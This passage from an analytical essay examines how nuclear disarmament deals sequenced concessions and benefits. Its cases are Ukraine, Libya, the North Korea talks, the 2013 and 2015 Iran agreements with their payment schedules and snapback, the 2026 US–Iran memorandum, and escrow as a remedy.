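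A common reply is that Ukraine lost little, because it could not have used the weapons. Both governments said that launching the missiles took orders from Russian headquarters as well as from the Ukrainian president. Russia had also removed the firing devices from the warheads in storage. Soon after independence, officers of the missile force in Ukraine briefed Ukrainian officials on what an independent arsenal would require. They said the warheads would last no more than 10 to 15 years, Ukraine had no site for testing them, and the facilities to maintain and replace them would cost billions of dollars that it did not have.

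Some of Pifer's evidence points the other way. In the autumn of 1993 American officials learned, to their surprise, that only Ukrainian troops were guarding the stored warheads and manning the launch posts. They thought Ukraine might be technically able to gain sole control of the missiles, though they considered Russian warnings about this overstated.

The reply is persuasive about 1994, when Ukraine had no working deterrent of its own and would have faced isolation if it had tried to build one. It is less conclusive about 2014. With twenty years and a skilled missile industry, Ukraine might have built a small nuclear force by then, or Russia might have attacked to prevent it. Ukraine certainly gave up something that two powerful governments badly wanted, and it could trade it only once.

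### A benefit that takes decades to deliver

A state that disarms in return for a security promise gives up its programme early but receives the protection over many years. Suppose the recipient in the invented deal permanently gives up something worth 50 within two years, in return for protection worth 5 a year for twenty years. It would receive 100 over the full term, but if the protection stops when the disarmament schedule ends, it will have received only 10 and be down 40. It needs ten years of protection to break even.

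Even this calculation overstates the promise's value, because protection is worth most in the year when somebody would otherwise attack. If the promise fails in the twentieth year, the nineteen peaceful years before it do little to make up for the loss.

A state that disarms before it is paid has to trust the other side's future governments, because different people may be in charge when the benefits are due. The leaders who intervened in Libya were not the ones who had negotiated with Gaddafi, and Vladimir Putin had not signed the Budapest Memorandum.

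### North Korea declines to go first

Bolton dated his Libya model to 2003 and 2004, leaving out the events of 2011. North Korea rejected the model within weeks. In a statement published in the BBC's *North Korea*, Kim Gye-gwan, North Korea's envoy at the Six-Party Talks, attacked the formula of "abandoning nuclear weapons first, compensating afterwards" and said it was not a sign of any intention to solve the problem through dialogue.

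North Korea also had much more to lose than Libya by going first. The Arms Control Association's *'Libya Model' Upsets Summit Planning* noted that North Korea had 10 to 20 warheads, plants making both plutonium and enriched uranium, a test site and missiles that could reach the United States. Inspectors would have had much more to find there, and they had missed some material even in Libya, where the government was cooperating.

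North Korea preferred what Kim Jong Un called "phased, synchronized" steps. In April 2018 he announced a halt to nuclear and long-range missile tests, though SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, noted that he did not say whether he would accept a verifiable cap on his weapons. In May North Korea blew up tunnels at its test site in front of journalists but no nuclear experts. After Trump and Kim met in Singapore that June, Trump suspended large military exercises with South Korea, and North Korea partly dismantled a rocket-engine test stand. Each side could undo these steps fairly easily, and the two had not yet agreed on the order of the remaining steps.

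They met again in Hanoi on 27 and 28 February 2019. North Korea offered to dismantle its plutonium and uranium plants at Yongbyon permanently while American experts watched. In return, it wanted relief from the sanctions that "hamper the economy and the livelihood of our people", said Foreign Minister Ri Yong Ho, whose remarks CNN reported in *North Korea asked for only a partial lifting of sanctions* (2019). The Arms Control Association's *Hanoi Summit Ends Abruptly* (2019) reports that he also offered a permanent halt to nuclear and missile tests, and that he meant the sanctions in five UN resolutions from 2016 and 2017. These resolutions banned exports of coal, iron, seafood and textiles and capped imports of oil.

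Trump wanted a comprehensive deal. Reuters revealed in *With a piece of paper, Trump called on Kim to hand over* (2019) that he gave Kim a paper calling for the transfer of North Korea's nuclear weapons and bomb fuel to the United States. Trump later called Bolton's remark about Libya "one of the dumbest things I've ever seen on television", a comment CBS News put to Bolton, but the paper made much the same demand. After the summit, Bolton said Trump had offered "an enormous economic future" in exchange for complete disarmament and would not accept an "action for action kind of arrangement".

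Trump told reporters that North Korea had wanted sanctions lifted "in their entirety", while Ri insisted that it had asked for only part. Ri was literally correct, because the restrictions on arms, luxury goods and items with military uses would have stayed. But the five resolutions contained the measures most likely to isolate the North Korean economy, and Trump had good reason to think he was being asked to give up most of his bargaining power. In return, North Korea would have given up only some of its capacity to make new bombs. American intelligence reports described other enrichment plants outside Yongbyon, and North Korea would have kept its existing warheads. Washington would then have had to bargain for them with whatever inducements it had left.

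Kim had an equally good reason to refuse the order of steps the Americans proposed, since he could not have recovered his warheads once they were in the United States.

A smaller trade was available. South Korean president Moon Jae-in had proposed sanctions waivers for joint projects, such as reopening an industrial park at Kaesong, in return for steps towards disarmament. The United States could have traded such a waiver for the closure of one or two plants at Yongbyon, and let the waiver lapse if North Korea restarted them. Stephen Biegun, the American negotiator, had suggested incremental relief before the summit. But the negotiators had held regular talks for only about two months, and both leaders arrived with large demands.

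Smaller trades would still have left the warheads for last. The Nautilus Institute's roadmap supports a phased settlement, but predicts that North Korea will keep its weapons until it has seen peace survive several administrations from both main parties in Washington and Seoul. That could easily take a decade. An American president who accepted such a schedule would have to defend sanctions relief while North Korea still had nuclear weapons, and would leave office without knowing whether it would ever give them up.

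## How did the Iran deals of 2013 and 2015 stage sanctions relief?

Iran's programme was easier to bargain over in stages than North Korea's, because Iran had no warheads to hold back until the end and inspectors could weigh or count most of what it did have. Iran enriched uranium by spinning it as a gas in centrifuges, which raised the share of the isotope uranium-235. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to less than 5%, and a bomb needs about 90%. In January 2014 Iran had 209 kilograms of gas enriched to 20%, a little less than it would have needed to make one weapon by enriching the gas further.

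Iran made two deals with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, which together with the European Union are called the E3/EU+3. Under the first, the interim *Joint Plan of Action* (E3/EU+3 and Iran, 2013), Iran would freeze most of its nuclear programme for six months and get rid of its uranium gas enriched to 20% while the two sides negotiated a lasting deal. In return, it would get sanctions relief worth $6–7 billion. The largest part was access to $4.2 billion of its own oil revenue, held in restricted accounts abroad.

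### Eight payments in six months

The schedule comes from an American government summary, reproduced in The Iran Primer's *White House* (2014).

| Date in 2014 | Payment | Running total | What inspectors had to confirm first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 February | $550 million | $0.55 billion | Iran is keeping its commitments |
| 1 March | $450 million | $1.00 billion | **Half of the required dilution is done** |
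| 7 March | $550 million | $1.55 billion | Iran is keeping its commitments |
| 10 April | $550 million | $2.10 billion | Iran is keeping its commitments |
| 15 April | $450 million | $2.55 billion | **All of the required dilution is done** |
| 14 May | $550 million | $3.10 billion | Iran is keeping its commitments |
| 17 June | $550 million | $3.65 billion | Iran is keeping its commitments |
| 20 July | $550 million | $4.20 billion | Iran has fulfilled every commitment |

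The "required dilution" covered half of the 20% gas, about 105 kilograms. Iran was to turn the other half into a powder for reactor fuel by the end of the six months.

Iran stopped enriching uranium to 20% on 20 January 2014, twelve days before any money moved. The powers suspended some trade sanctions the same day, but an American official conceded in Iran Watch's *Background Briefing on the Implementation Plan* (2014) that these suspensions would be worth nothing to Iran on the first day.

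The last payment came on the last day because nobody could judge several of Iran's promises before then. The freeze had to hold for all six months, and the powder was not due until the end. Iran had also agreed to cap its stock of uranium enriched to 5% or less, but the cap applied only at the end, and Iran was late finishing the plant it needed to meet it. According to the Arms Control Association's *SECTION 2* (2014), a guide to the deal, the stock grew from about 7,600 kilograms in January to 8,475 in May. The increase broke no rule, but it gave the powers a good reason to hold back some money. If they had paid the final instalment in June, Iran could have missed the cap in July and still received all the money.

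The official in the briefing described the schedule as smooth, with no "balloon payment" at the end, but the last three instalments came to $1.65 billion, or 39% of the total.

Inspectors could visit the enrichment plants every day, so they would probably have noticed a restart well before the next monthly payment. If Iran had taken one instalment and then broken the freeze, it would usually have received $550 million without keeping its side of the deal. That figure rose to $1 billion on the two occasions when two payments fell within a week of each other. The money already belonged to Iran, so the powers were risking only bargaining power, and they had plenty left because about $100 billion of Iran's foreign reserves stayed blocked or restricted.

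Iran was most exposed just before the payments for dilution and the payment on the last day. On the morning of 15 April, it had diluted all 105 kilograms, and the powers still owed it $450 million for the second half. If they had refused to pay, Iran would have lost that money and had to enrich the uranium again. They paid, and Reuters (2014) reported that month that Iran had received $2.55 billion, the scheduled amount.

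The negotiators did not reach a lasting agreement by July, so they extended the interim deal by four months. Under the *Summary of Understandings Related to the Implementation and Extension* (2014), published by Iran Watch, Iran got $2.8 billion for those four months, the same $700 million a month as before. It also agreed to make 25 kilograms of the powder into reactor fuel, which would be harder to turn back into bomb material. Further extensions kept the interim deal going until January 2016.

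The deal also survived two quarrels like those that had hurt the Six-Party Talks. While the two sides were still working out the details, Washington penalised more companies and people under its existing sanctions, and Iran reacted badly. But the text ruled out only *new* nuclear-related sanctions, and American officials said they had told Iran from the outset that they would keep enforcing the old ones. The Six-Party Talks had not set out which kinds of pressure were allowed when the Treasury acted against the bank in Macau. The second quarrel came in November 2014, when inspectors reported that Iran was feeding uranium gas into a new type of centrifuge. Iran said the deal allowed this, and Washington called the text ambiguous. Iran agreed to stop, which the Arms Control Association takes as a sign that both sides wanted to preserve the deal.

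### Five dates in the 2015 deal

The two sides finished the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action in Vienna in July 2015. *Annex V*, the implementation plan as published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), sets out the order of steps.

| Day | Date | Iran's step | The powers' step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finalisation | 14 July 2015 | Endorses the text | Endorse it and send a resolution to the UN Security Council, which adopts it on 20 July |
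| Adoption | 18 October 2015 | Prepares and carries out the physical cuts | The EU passes a law ending sanctions and the United States signs waivers, neither yet in force |
| Implementation | 16 January 2016 | Has completed the cuts, as inspectors confirm | The UN, EU and United States lift most nuclear-related sanctions |
| Transition | October 2023 at the latest | Asks its parliament to ratify wider inspection rights | The EU lifts more sanctions, UN missile restrictions end, and the US government asks Congress to repeal what it has been waiving |
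| Termination | October 2025 | No new step; its limit on centrifuges ends about three months later and its cap on enrichment levels in 2031 | The UN resolution expires and the EU ends its remaining nuclear sanctions |

Iran had to complete a long list of steps before relief began, which the IAEA's *Verification and Monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2016) itemizes. Iran removed more than 13,000 of its roughly 19,000 centrifuges and stored them under seal. It stopped enriching at Fordow, an underground plant. It removed the core of the unfinished Arak reactor, which could have made plutonium for bombs, and filled the openings with concrete. It also cut its enriched uranium to under 300 kilograms, a reduction of 98% according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2017). Most of the excess left by ship for Russia on 28 December 2015.

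Iran put off the steps that were hardest to undo. While the dismantling was under way, the Arms Control Association's *Iran Dismantling Centrifuges, IAEA Says* noted that none of the machines removed so far had been enriching uranium. Davenport's *IAEA Finds Iran Did Weapons Work* (2016) recounts that Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, said in October that some obligations, including removing the Arak core, would have to wait until the IAEA closed its inquiry into Iran's past weapons research. The IAEA's board closed the inquiry on 15 December. Iran's enriched uranium left the country thirteen days later, and by then Russia had delivered 137 of the 140 tonnes of natural uranium it owed in exchange.

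Iran was therefore most exposed for a few weeks around the new year, when it had given up its uranium and was removing the reactor core but had received none of the new relief. The powers kept this period short by preparing the relief in advance. The European law and the American waivers were already signed, and the UN sanctions would end as soon as the Security Council received the inspectors' report. The relief needed no further vote after Iran had done its part, so nobody could demand more concessions in exchange for a vote.

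On 16 January the EU ended its oil embargo and reconnected most Iranian banks. The United States stopped penalising foreign companies for buying Iranian oil or dealing with Iran's central bank, and took hundreds of names off its blacklists. *The Iran Agreement and the Sanctions Question* (Wan 2015) put the assets that Iran could now reach at about $100 billion. A UN arms embargo was to last until 2020 and missile restrictions until 2023. Some American sanctions had no end date, including the penalties over terrorism, human rights and missiles, and the ban on Iran's use of American banks.

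### Did early relief use up the pressure?

Wan thought the timetable was closer to what Iran had wanted, with most of the relief in the first stage. Perkovich, Hibbs and colleagues (2015), in *Parsing the Iran Deal*, described the risks of early relief. Countries that had started trading with Iran might not want to stop, even if Iran cheated. Iran might become less willing to comply as fewer sanctions remained to be lifted. And a stronger Iranian economy could better withstand renewed sanctions.

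Defenders answered that the powers could take the relief back. UN Security Council Resolution 2231 (2015) created a procedure, known as snapback, that restores lifted sanctions without a new vote to impose them, which Russia or China could have vetoed. Once a participant in the deal reports "significant non-performance", the Council has 30 days to pass a resolution that keeps the sanctions lifted. If it doesn't, the old sanctions return, so a single veto by the United States, Britain or France is enough to restore them.

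Baruch tried to solve the same problem in 1946 by asking the Soviet Union to give up its veto over punishments, but it refused. Under snapback, every permanent member kept its veto but could use it only to bring the sanctions back.

On paper, the procedure was also fast enough to restore sanctions before Iran could produce enough uranium for a bomb. A joint commission, foreign ministers and an advisory board would first have up to 35 days to consider a complaint, unless the parties agreed to extend the talks. The 30 days at the Council brought the total to 65 days. The American government estimated that Iran would need a year to produce enough uranium under the deal, up from two or three months. The Institute for Science and International Security estimated 7 to 13 months, because Iran could reinstall better centrifuges from storage. Even if sanctions were restored in time, they might not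 stop a government that had already decided to build a bomb.

But snapback was a very large penalty for a small violation. Iran had declared in the text that it might stop carrying out its commitments altogether if sanctions returned "in whole or in part". A power that caught Iran a few kilograms over a limit was therefore unlikely to risk the whole agreement.

The procedure protected only one side. If the United States restored its own sanctions, Iran could complain to the joint commission and then stop meeting its commitments, but it could not force the United States to lift the sanctions again.

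### The benefit that banks would not deliver

From January 2016 foreign companies could legally do a lot of business with Iran, but many large banks refused to handle the payments. Dollar payments usually pass through American banks, which Iran still could not use. A European bank that let an Iranian payment pass through New York could face an enormous fine. BNP Paribas, a French bank, had agreed in 2014 to pay almost $9 billion for moving money for Sudan, Iran and Cuba. The fees on Iranian business were tiny compared with such a fine, so banks avoided even plainly legal transactions, a practice sanctions lawyers call over-compliance.

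In May 2016 Secretary of State John Kerry met European bankers in London and told them that legitimate business with Iran was allowed. HSBC's chief legal officer responded in a newspaper article that the bank did not intend to do any new business there.

*The P5+1 and Iran Nuclear Deal Alert, January 21* (Davenport, 2016) reported that the US Treasury sanctioned eleven people and entities linked to Iran's missiles the day after Implementation Day. The deal did not cover missiles, so the new sanctions did not violate it, but they gave cautious banks another reason to wait.

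Snapback made sanctions relief safer for the powers to give, but it probably further reduced the relief's value to Iran. A bank considering a ten-year loan to an Iranian company had to allow for UN sanctions returning within about two months of a complaint. The resolution offered existing contracts some protection, but only if they were consistent with the old sanctions as well as the new rules.

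The negotiators could have defined relief by its results, for instance by requiring that Iran receive a set amount through ordinary banks before it had to take its next step. But Washington could not order a German bank to lend to Iran, just as it could not make banks handle the Macau money in 2007.

### The American exit

President Trump announced on 8 May 2018 that the United States was leaving the deal, and his administration restored US sanctions in two rounds by November. Inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping its nuclear commitments, and the IAEA's director general said so again on 9 May. Trump objected mainly to the deal's terms, because its key limits would expire and it did nothing about missiles or Iran's support for armed groups in the region.

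The schedule of the 2015 deal had made it easy for the United States to leave. The American government did not have to ask Congress to repeal any sanctions until October 2023, more than seven years after Iran's main cuts. Until then, much of the American relief rested on waivers, which a president could stop renewing. Iran had shipped out its uranium and poured concrete into its reactor core before the relief began. The interim deal had exchanged reversible steps on both sides, but in the 2015 deal Iran took some of its least reversible steps in return for waivers, the most reversible step the United States could offer.

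Iran was not left with nothing. It had sold oil freely for more than two years, and it still had its centrifuges in storage.

Later events also weaken the critics' fear that early relief would use up the pressure on Iran. European governments opposed the new American sanctions and urged their companies to stay in Iran. The large companies left anyway because they could not risk losing the American market, and Iran's oil exports collapsed. The United States had rebuilt most of the pressure almost alone, and Iran turned out to be the side that had given up too much too early.

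### Iran takes back its limits one at a time

Iran kept to the deal for about a year after the American withdrawal, according to a foreign ministry statement in Iran International's *E3 says Iran left no choice but to reimpose UN sanctions* (2025). In May 2019 it began dropping the deal's limits in stages, usually about two months apart. By July it had exceeded the caps on its stockpile and on enrichment levels. It dropped the limits on centrifuge research in September, resumed enrichment at Fordow in November, and said in January 2020 that it would no longer observe any limit on its number of centrifuges.

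Iran announced these steps in advance and said it would reverse them if it got the promised benefits. It hoped the pauses between steps would give European governments time to restore some trade. They tried but could not protect their companies from American penalties. In 2021 Iran went much further, enriching uranium first to 20% and then to 60%, which is close to weapons grade.

The steps that were hard to undo lasted longest. Iran never put the old Arak core back, but it could return centrifuges to use within months. Rebuilding the stockpile took longer, but by September 2025 it was 48 times the limit, according to the *E3 joint statement on Iran* (German Federal Foreign Office, 2025), issued by France, Germany and the United Kingdom.

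### Who returns first?

Joe Biden took office in January 2021 wanting to rejoin the deal, and Iran said it wanted this too. But Khamenei insisted that the United States lift its sanctions first, since it had left the deal first, and said Iran would check the results before acting. Biden said he would not lift sanctions until Iran stopped breaking the deal's limits. Indirect talks opened in Vienna that April, and much of the work went into a timetable for both countries to return in matched steps.

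Even a matched timetable was hard to write. Inspectors can count centrifuges in a few days, but Iran would have needed months to learn whether it could sell oil and get paid. Its experience with the banks gave it good reason to want that time. The powers, for their part, could not undo what Iran's engineers had learned from two years of running more advanced centrifuges.

Iran also asked for a guarantee that the United States would not leave the deal again under its next president. Biden could not give one. A treaty would have needed two-thirds of the Senate, which he had no prospect of winning, and a later president might have withdrawn from it anyway. One possible substitute was letting Iran keep its advanced centrifuges in sealed storage instead of destroying them, so that it could respond faster if the United States broke its word. But that would have made Iran's restraint easier to reverse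 and so less valuable to the powers.

The talks stalled in 2022. The E3 blame Iran, which they say rejected two offers that year, while Iran says the Europeans and Americans lacked good faith. The two sides disagreed over the order of return and the guarantee, but also over the American terrorism listing of Iran's Revolutionary Guards and an IAEA inquiry into uranium traces at undeclared sites.

### Snapback in September 2025

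The power to use snapback would expire with the UN resolution on 18 October 2025, so the Europeans had to use it before then or not at all. As the date approached, Iran was further from the deal than ever. Israel and the United States had bombed its nuclear sites in June, and Iran had stopped cooperating with inspectors.

In July the E3 offered to extend the deadline once if Iran resumed talks with the United States, met its inspection duties and dealt with its highly enriched uranium. Iran announced some inspections, but this did not appear to be enough for the Europeans (Davenport, *European Countries Move to Restore UN Sanctions on Iran*, 2025). They triggered snapback on 28 August. On 19 September only four of the Council's fifteen members voted to keep the sanctions lifted (Arms Control Association, *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*, 2025). The E3 declared the old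 resolutions back in force from 28 September, and the EU restored its own sanctions.

As the procedure's designers intended, Russia and China could not block it, but they could refuse to recognise the result. Opinio Juris' *UN Sanctions on Iran* (2026) sets out their position, which Iran shares, that the European move was legally flawed and that the resolution therefore expired in October, ending the UN sanctions for good. Sanctions that two major trading partners ignore put much less pressure on Iran than those the Council lifted in 2016.

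Snapback also came more than six years after Iran first exceeded the limits. The E3 had held back while there was some hope of reviving the deal, because using their largest penalty would have ended that hope. By 2025 American sanctions were already doing most of the economic damage, so the threat of UN sanctions probably added little. Iran did not return to compliance, and inspectors could no longer say where its highly enriched uranium was. Washington and Tehran next tried putting relief first instead, in the memorandum of June 2026.

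## What happened when relief came first in the 2026 US–Iran memorandum?

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz to most shipping, and the US Navy blockaded Iran's ports. On 17 June, Donald Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a memorandum that declared the war over and gave them 60 days to negotiate a final deal.

### What was due when

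An American official read the memorandum's fourteen paragraphs aloud to reporters, and Arab News' *FULL TEXT* (2026) reproduces them. The table lists the main steps in order, with paragraph numbers in brackets.

| When | Iran's step | The United States' step |
|---|---|---|
| On signing | Arranges safe passage through Hormuz, free of charge for 60 days (5) | Starts lifting the blockade (4) and issues waivers for oil exports (10) |
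| Within 30 days | Clears mines and restores traffic (5) | Finishes lifting the blockade (4) |
| Until the final deal | Keeps its nuclear programme as it is (9) | Imposes no new sanctions and sends no more forces (9) |
| Unclear | None | Makes Iran's frozen funds usable (11) |
| Under the final deal | At a minimum, dilutes its enriched uranium under IAEA supervision (8) | Ends all sanctions (7) |

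The blockade was to ease in proportion to the shipping that Iran restored, which made the exchange action for action in very small steps. If half the usual number of ships were passing through Hormuz, the United States would presumably let about half the usual traffic reach Iran's ports.

Under paragraph 13 of the memorandum, talks on the final deal would start only after the two sides had begun to carry out the ceasefire, safe passage, the end of the blockade, the oil waivers and the release of funds. The talks would go on only as long as those measures continued. Iran therefore did not have to negotiate over its uranium until American relief had begun, and either government could delay the nuclear talks by complaining about ships or money.

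The text was unclear about when the frozen funds were due. In the version the official read out, the United States would make them available "upon the implementation of this MOU". Iran Watch's *Islamabad Memorandum of Understanding* (2026) has a full stop before that phrase, so the phrase begins the next sentence, which is about agreeing on procedures for the release. Iran could expect its money as soon as the memorandum took effect under the first version, but only a discussion about procedures under the second. In both versions the two sides would settle the procedures during the negotiations, but under paragraph 13 the negotiations could not start until work on releasing the funds had begun.

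In *How to read the US-Iran draft agreement*, McGurk (2026), a former American negotiator, writes that an earlier draft linked the money to progress towards a final deal. The final text dropped that link.

### Two exchanges in one document

The memorandum contained two exchanges, though commentators often discuss it as a single trade of relief for nuclear promises. In one, Iran would let ships through Hormuz, and the United States would end the blockade and let Iran sell oil. Radio Pakistan's *US, Iran electronically sign historic Islamabad MoU* (2026) reported that Pakistan, the main mediator, presented the first step as a matched pair, with both sides acting immediately, Iran to reopen the strait and the United States to lift its blockade. Neither side risked much, because anyone could count the tankers and either side could reverse its step within days.

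The oil waivers made this exchange uneven. By reopening the strait, Iran was only restoring what had existed before the war. The United States was lifting a wartime blockade and also waiving sanctions that were years older. McGurk thought the deal would have been good if it had covered only the strait and the blockade.

In the other exchange, Iran would accept nuclear limits in return for sanctions relief, but both sides put most of this off until the final deal. Iran reaffirmed that it would not acquire nuclear weapons, a promise it had also made in 2015, and agreed to leave its programme as it was. It did not have to dilute, ship out or seal anything in June. But at the start it received the right to sell oil, one of the main inducements the United States could have offered for such steps. Under the interim deal of 2013, by contrast, Iran had stopped its most advanced enrichment twelve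 days before it received any money.

### Was Iran paid first?

Critics said the memorandum put Iran's benefits first. In CSIS's *Iran Won the Negotiation, Even Though It Lost the War*, Emily Harding wrote that Iran got most of what it wanted "up front", before talks on a final deal had started. McGurk cited estimates that the oil waivers alone would bring in $60–70 billion a year, and thought the United States had given away much of its leverage in exchange for reopening the strait. Davenport (2026) reports in *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* that politicians from both American parties made similar complaints.

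The administration answered that it could turn the relief up or down. A senior official quoted in The Express Tribune's *What's in the MOU* (2026) described "a dial" that would bring Iran more relief as its behaviour improved. The Treasury did limit the waiver. *General License X*, which its sanctions office, OFAC, signed on 21 June, allowed sales of Iranian oil only until 21 August. O'Casey (2026), writing for the law firm Holland & Knight, noted that the license was the second temporary permission since the war began and was broader than the first. It also let buyers pay in dollars, which Iran could not accept after the 2015 deal.

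The administration's defence fits the licence better than it fits the memorandum. Paragraph 10 called for waivers "until the termination of sanctions", with no end date and no mention of Iran's behaviour. Washington itself made the relief adjustable by issuing a 60-day licence instead of the open-ended one the text described. That was prudent, but it gave Iran a reason to say it had received less than the text promised.

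In a post reproduced in The Express Tribune's *US authorizes Iranian oil sales amid talks on final peace deal* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also said that Iran had committed in return to free transit and to letting IAEA inspectors into the country. Two days later Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said there was "no plan for access to the attacked facilities" and that the final agreement would settle inspections. The memorandum did not require Iran to admit inspectors before the final agreement, so the Americans were relying on a commitment outside the text, as they had in 2008 with the oral promise about sampling in North Korea.

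A senior Iranian official said the United States first violated the memorandum within 48 hours, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US-Iran talks hit impasse as MoU's 60-day deadline expires*. Iran's grievances included a shipping lane that the United States had opened along the coast of Oman and that Iran did not manage. Iran's chief negotiator, Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, also cited Israeli attacks in Lebanon. In the memorandum, the United States and Iran had declared an end to the fighting there on behalf of their "allies", but Israel said it was not bound by the agreement.

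Iran was also still waiting for its money. Geo News' *Why has the Iran-US ceasefire memorandum frayed?* (2026) reports that $6 billion of the frozen funds was in Qatari accounts, and that Qatar had transferred none of it to Tehran by 30 June. Vice President JD Vance had said that the United States and Qatar would control the money after its release and that Iran could spend it on American corn, soy and wheat. Iran had the stronger case on who controlled the money, because Paragraph 11 let its central bank choose who would be paid. Its case on timing depended on the placement of a full stop.

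### From signing to expiry

The first talks, held in Switzerland on 21 and 22 June, went fairly well. The mediators announced a high-level committee and working groups on nuclear issues, sanctions, monitoring and disputes. But later that month, less than two weeks after the signing, the United States accused Iran of sending drones against two ships in the strait and launched strikes in response. The negotiators still met again in Doha on 30 June and 1 July.

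On 7 July the Treasury cancelled the oil licence, calling Iran's actions in the strait "wholly unacceptable". OFAC's *General License X1* (2026) banned new purchases and loading from that day and gave traders until 17 July to finish existing deals. Any payment to sanctioned people or companies had to go into a blocked account in the United States. Iran could therefore have delivered oil in good faith under the first licence and then been unable to use the money.

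The licence had lasted sixteen days. At $60–70 billion a year, sales over that period would come to about $3 billion, and Iran probably received much less in usable money. Iran might have sold some of the oil without the licence, since independent Chinese refiners had long bought it at a discount despite the sanctions.

Trump declared the agreement "over" that week. Iran kept firing at ships that used the route it had not approved, and it declared the strait closed again. The United States bombed Iran for days and restored the blockade. By 16 July the interim deal had collapsed, according to *What remains of the Iran deal as fighting rages* (Krauss, 2026). Shipping, which had risen after the signing but stayed far below pre-war levels, had plummeted by then.

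*US and Iran seek Hormuz compromise as Trump keeps military option open* (Eichner and Ben Ari, 2026) reported that mediators from Oman and Qatar looked for a compromise in late July, but Iran still insisted that ships use a route under its control. The 60 days ran out on 17 August, and Trump said he did not intend to extend the memorandum (Al Bawaba, *Trump rejects extension of Iran memorandum as 60-day window expires*, 2026). Iran's foreign ministry spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, said the deadline was irrelevant because "we did not start any negotiations at all" (quoted in Berger, *U.S.–Iran MOU Deadline Expires*, 2026). In Iran's view, then, the meetings in Switzerland and Doha had not been talks on the final deal, and the conditions in paragraph 13 had never been met.

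### The order of steps or the wording?

If front-loading caused the collapse, we would expect Iran to have taken the relief and then refused to limit its nuclear programme. The memorandum failed too early to show whether Iran would have done this. Iran made no new nuclear concession, but it was not yet required to. It also still had most of the promised relief to lose when the attacks on ships began. A government that only wanted to collect the benefits would have done better to leave the ships alone until the Qatari money arrived.

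The dispute over the strait explains the timing better. Paragraph 5 required Iran to "make arrangements using its best efforts" so that merchant ships could pass safely. Iran took this as recognition of its right to manage the whole waterway. The United States and the Gulf states thought it meant only that Iran should help ships through and stop threatening them. Iran therefore saw the lane along the Omani coast as a breach of the agreement, while the United States thought Iran breached it by firing on ships that used the lane. Each government could believe that the other had cheated first. Better monitoring would not have helped, because they agreed on where the ships had sailed. Krauss also says this clause apparently undid the deal.

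The day after the signing, the nuclear policy scholar James Acton warned about loose wording in *The Latest Iran Deal Ignores the Lessons of the Past* (Acton, 2026). He recalls that Iran agreed with three European governments in 2003 to suspend "all uranium enrichment". Iran thought it could still make centrifuge parts and uranium gas, the Europeans disagreed, and the deal collapsed in less than a year. A second deal, in 2004, failed over the phrase "objective guarantees", which the Europeans thought required Iran to give up enrichment for good. Acton expected similar trouble over the nuclear "status quo" in the new memorandum, which did not specify whether Iran could dig out buried uranium in the name of cleaning up a bombed site. His general warning was right, although the trouble came from the shipping clause instead.

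The negotiators might not have been able to agree on clearer wording, though. If they had tried to specify who would run the strait, they might have had no agreement and no pause in the fighting. Precise wording also did not stop an American president from leaving the 2015 deal, which was 159 pages long.

The order of steps probably also did some damage by putting Iran's leverage at risk before the main bargaining began. Iran's strongest leverage was its hold on the strait, and it would have lost much of that leverage if ships had grown used to a safe route outside its control. The United States, meanwhile, would end its sanctions only under the final deal. Iran may therefore have preferred to fight early, as in Fearon's model of concessions that shift power. Paragraph 13 made this worse by letting a dispute over shipping block the nuclear talks as well.

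The Iranian officials who signed the memorandum may also not have fully controlled the Revolutionary Guards. Ravid (2026), in *Vance leads behind-the-scenes push for new Iran deal*, writes that the Guards resumed attacks on ships shortly after Iran's delegation in Switzerland had agreed to invite inspectors. Supreme Leader Mojtaba Khamenei had permitted the signing but said he had a "different view" of what the text should include. If the Guards were acting against the negotiators, a different order of steps would have helped only if it gave the Guards something of their own to lose.

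The critics were right that Iran owed very little on the nuclear side in return for early relief. Contrary to their fears, though, the United States kept its leverage, and it restored both the oil sanctions and the blockade within a month of the signing. But it could not regain the open strait by withdrawing the relief, because Iran could reverse its own step just as quickly.

### Proposals for a deal in phases

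In August Iran demanded more in return for reopening the strait. According to Berger, the terms it published on 8 August included an end to the blockade and sanctions, the withdrawal of American forces from around Iran, war reparations and the release of the frozen funds. In June Iran had accepted that some of this relief would come while the two sides worked toward a final deal. Iran also asked the United States, through mediators, to return to the memorandum and set a timetable for its commitments.

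By late September the two sides were discussing a narrower deal in New York. In the first phase Iran would reopen Hormuz and the United States would end the blockade and possibly give Iran some access to frozen funds, a senior Iranian official told Reuters (*US and Iran discuss phased deal to reopen Hormuz*, The Straits Times, 2026). Iran was willing to move its demand for transit fees into a side document, but not to give up administrative control of the strait. This first phase was close to the part of the June memorandum that McGurk had approved of, but it didn't resolve the problem that had wrecked the memorandum, which was that neither side wanted to give up its leverage first.

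A November proposal from Qatar and Pakistan reportedly moved nuclear steps earlier in the sequence. The only account is second-hand. *US, Iran Nearing Preliminary Nuclear Deal* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, relayed a report by the Saudi channel Al Arabiya. Iran would limit enrichment to 3.67%, the cap in the 2015 deal, and the two sides were discussing how to dilute its uranium enriched to 60%, perhaps with a third country's help. Inspectors would return, though their powers were still undecided. The United States could then unfreeze $6–9 billion, while the strait would reopen and the blockade would end immediately. If the report is accurate, Iran would have had to accept nuclear limits to get money that the June text had promised without them.

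The two sides have not agreed to either plan. No significant negotiations were under way on 4 December, according to Ravid's *Scoop* (2026). Iran wants the United States to lift sanctions and end the blockade before they meet, while American officials say they will not make concessions just to get a meeting. Trump has put off a decision until the new year. On 6 December Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi said Iran would not abandon talks, even though the United States had struck it during earlier rounds, according to Vedomosti's *Аракчи* (2026).

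## Can a third party hold the benefits until compliance is verified?

When neither side will give up its leverage first, as in the Iran talks of 2026, they can use escrow. The provider deposits the benefit with a holder, such as a central bank, under instructions that neither side can change alone. If an agreed certifier confirms that the agreed condition has been met, the holder passes the benefit to the recipient. If a deadline passes first, the holder returns it.

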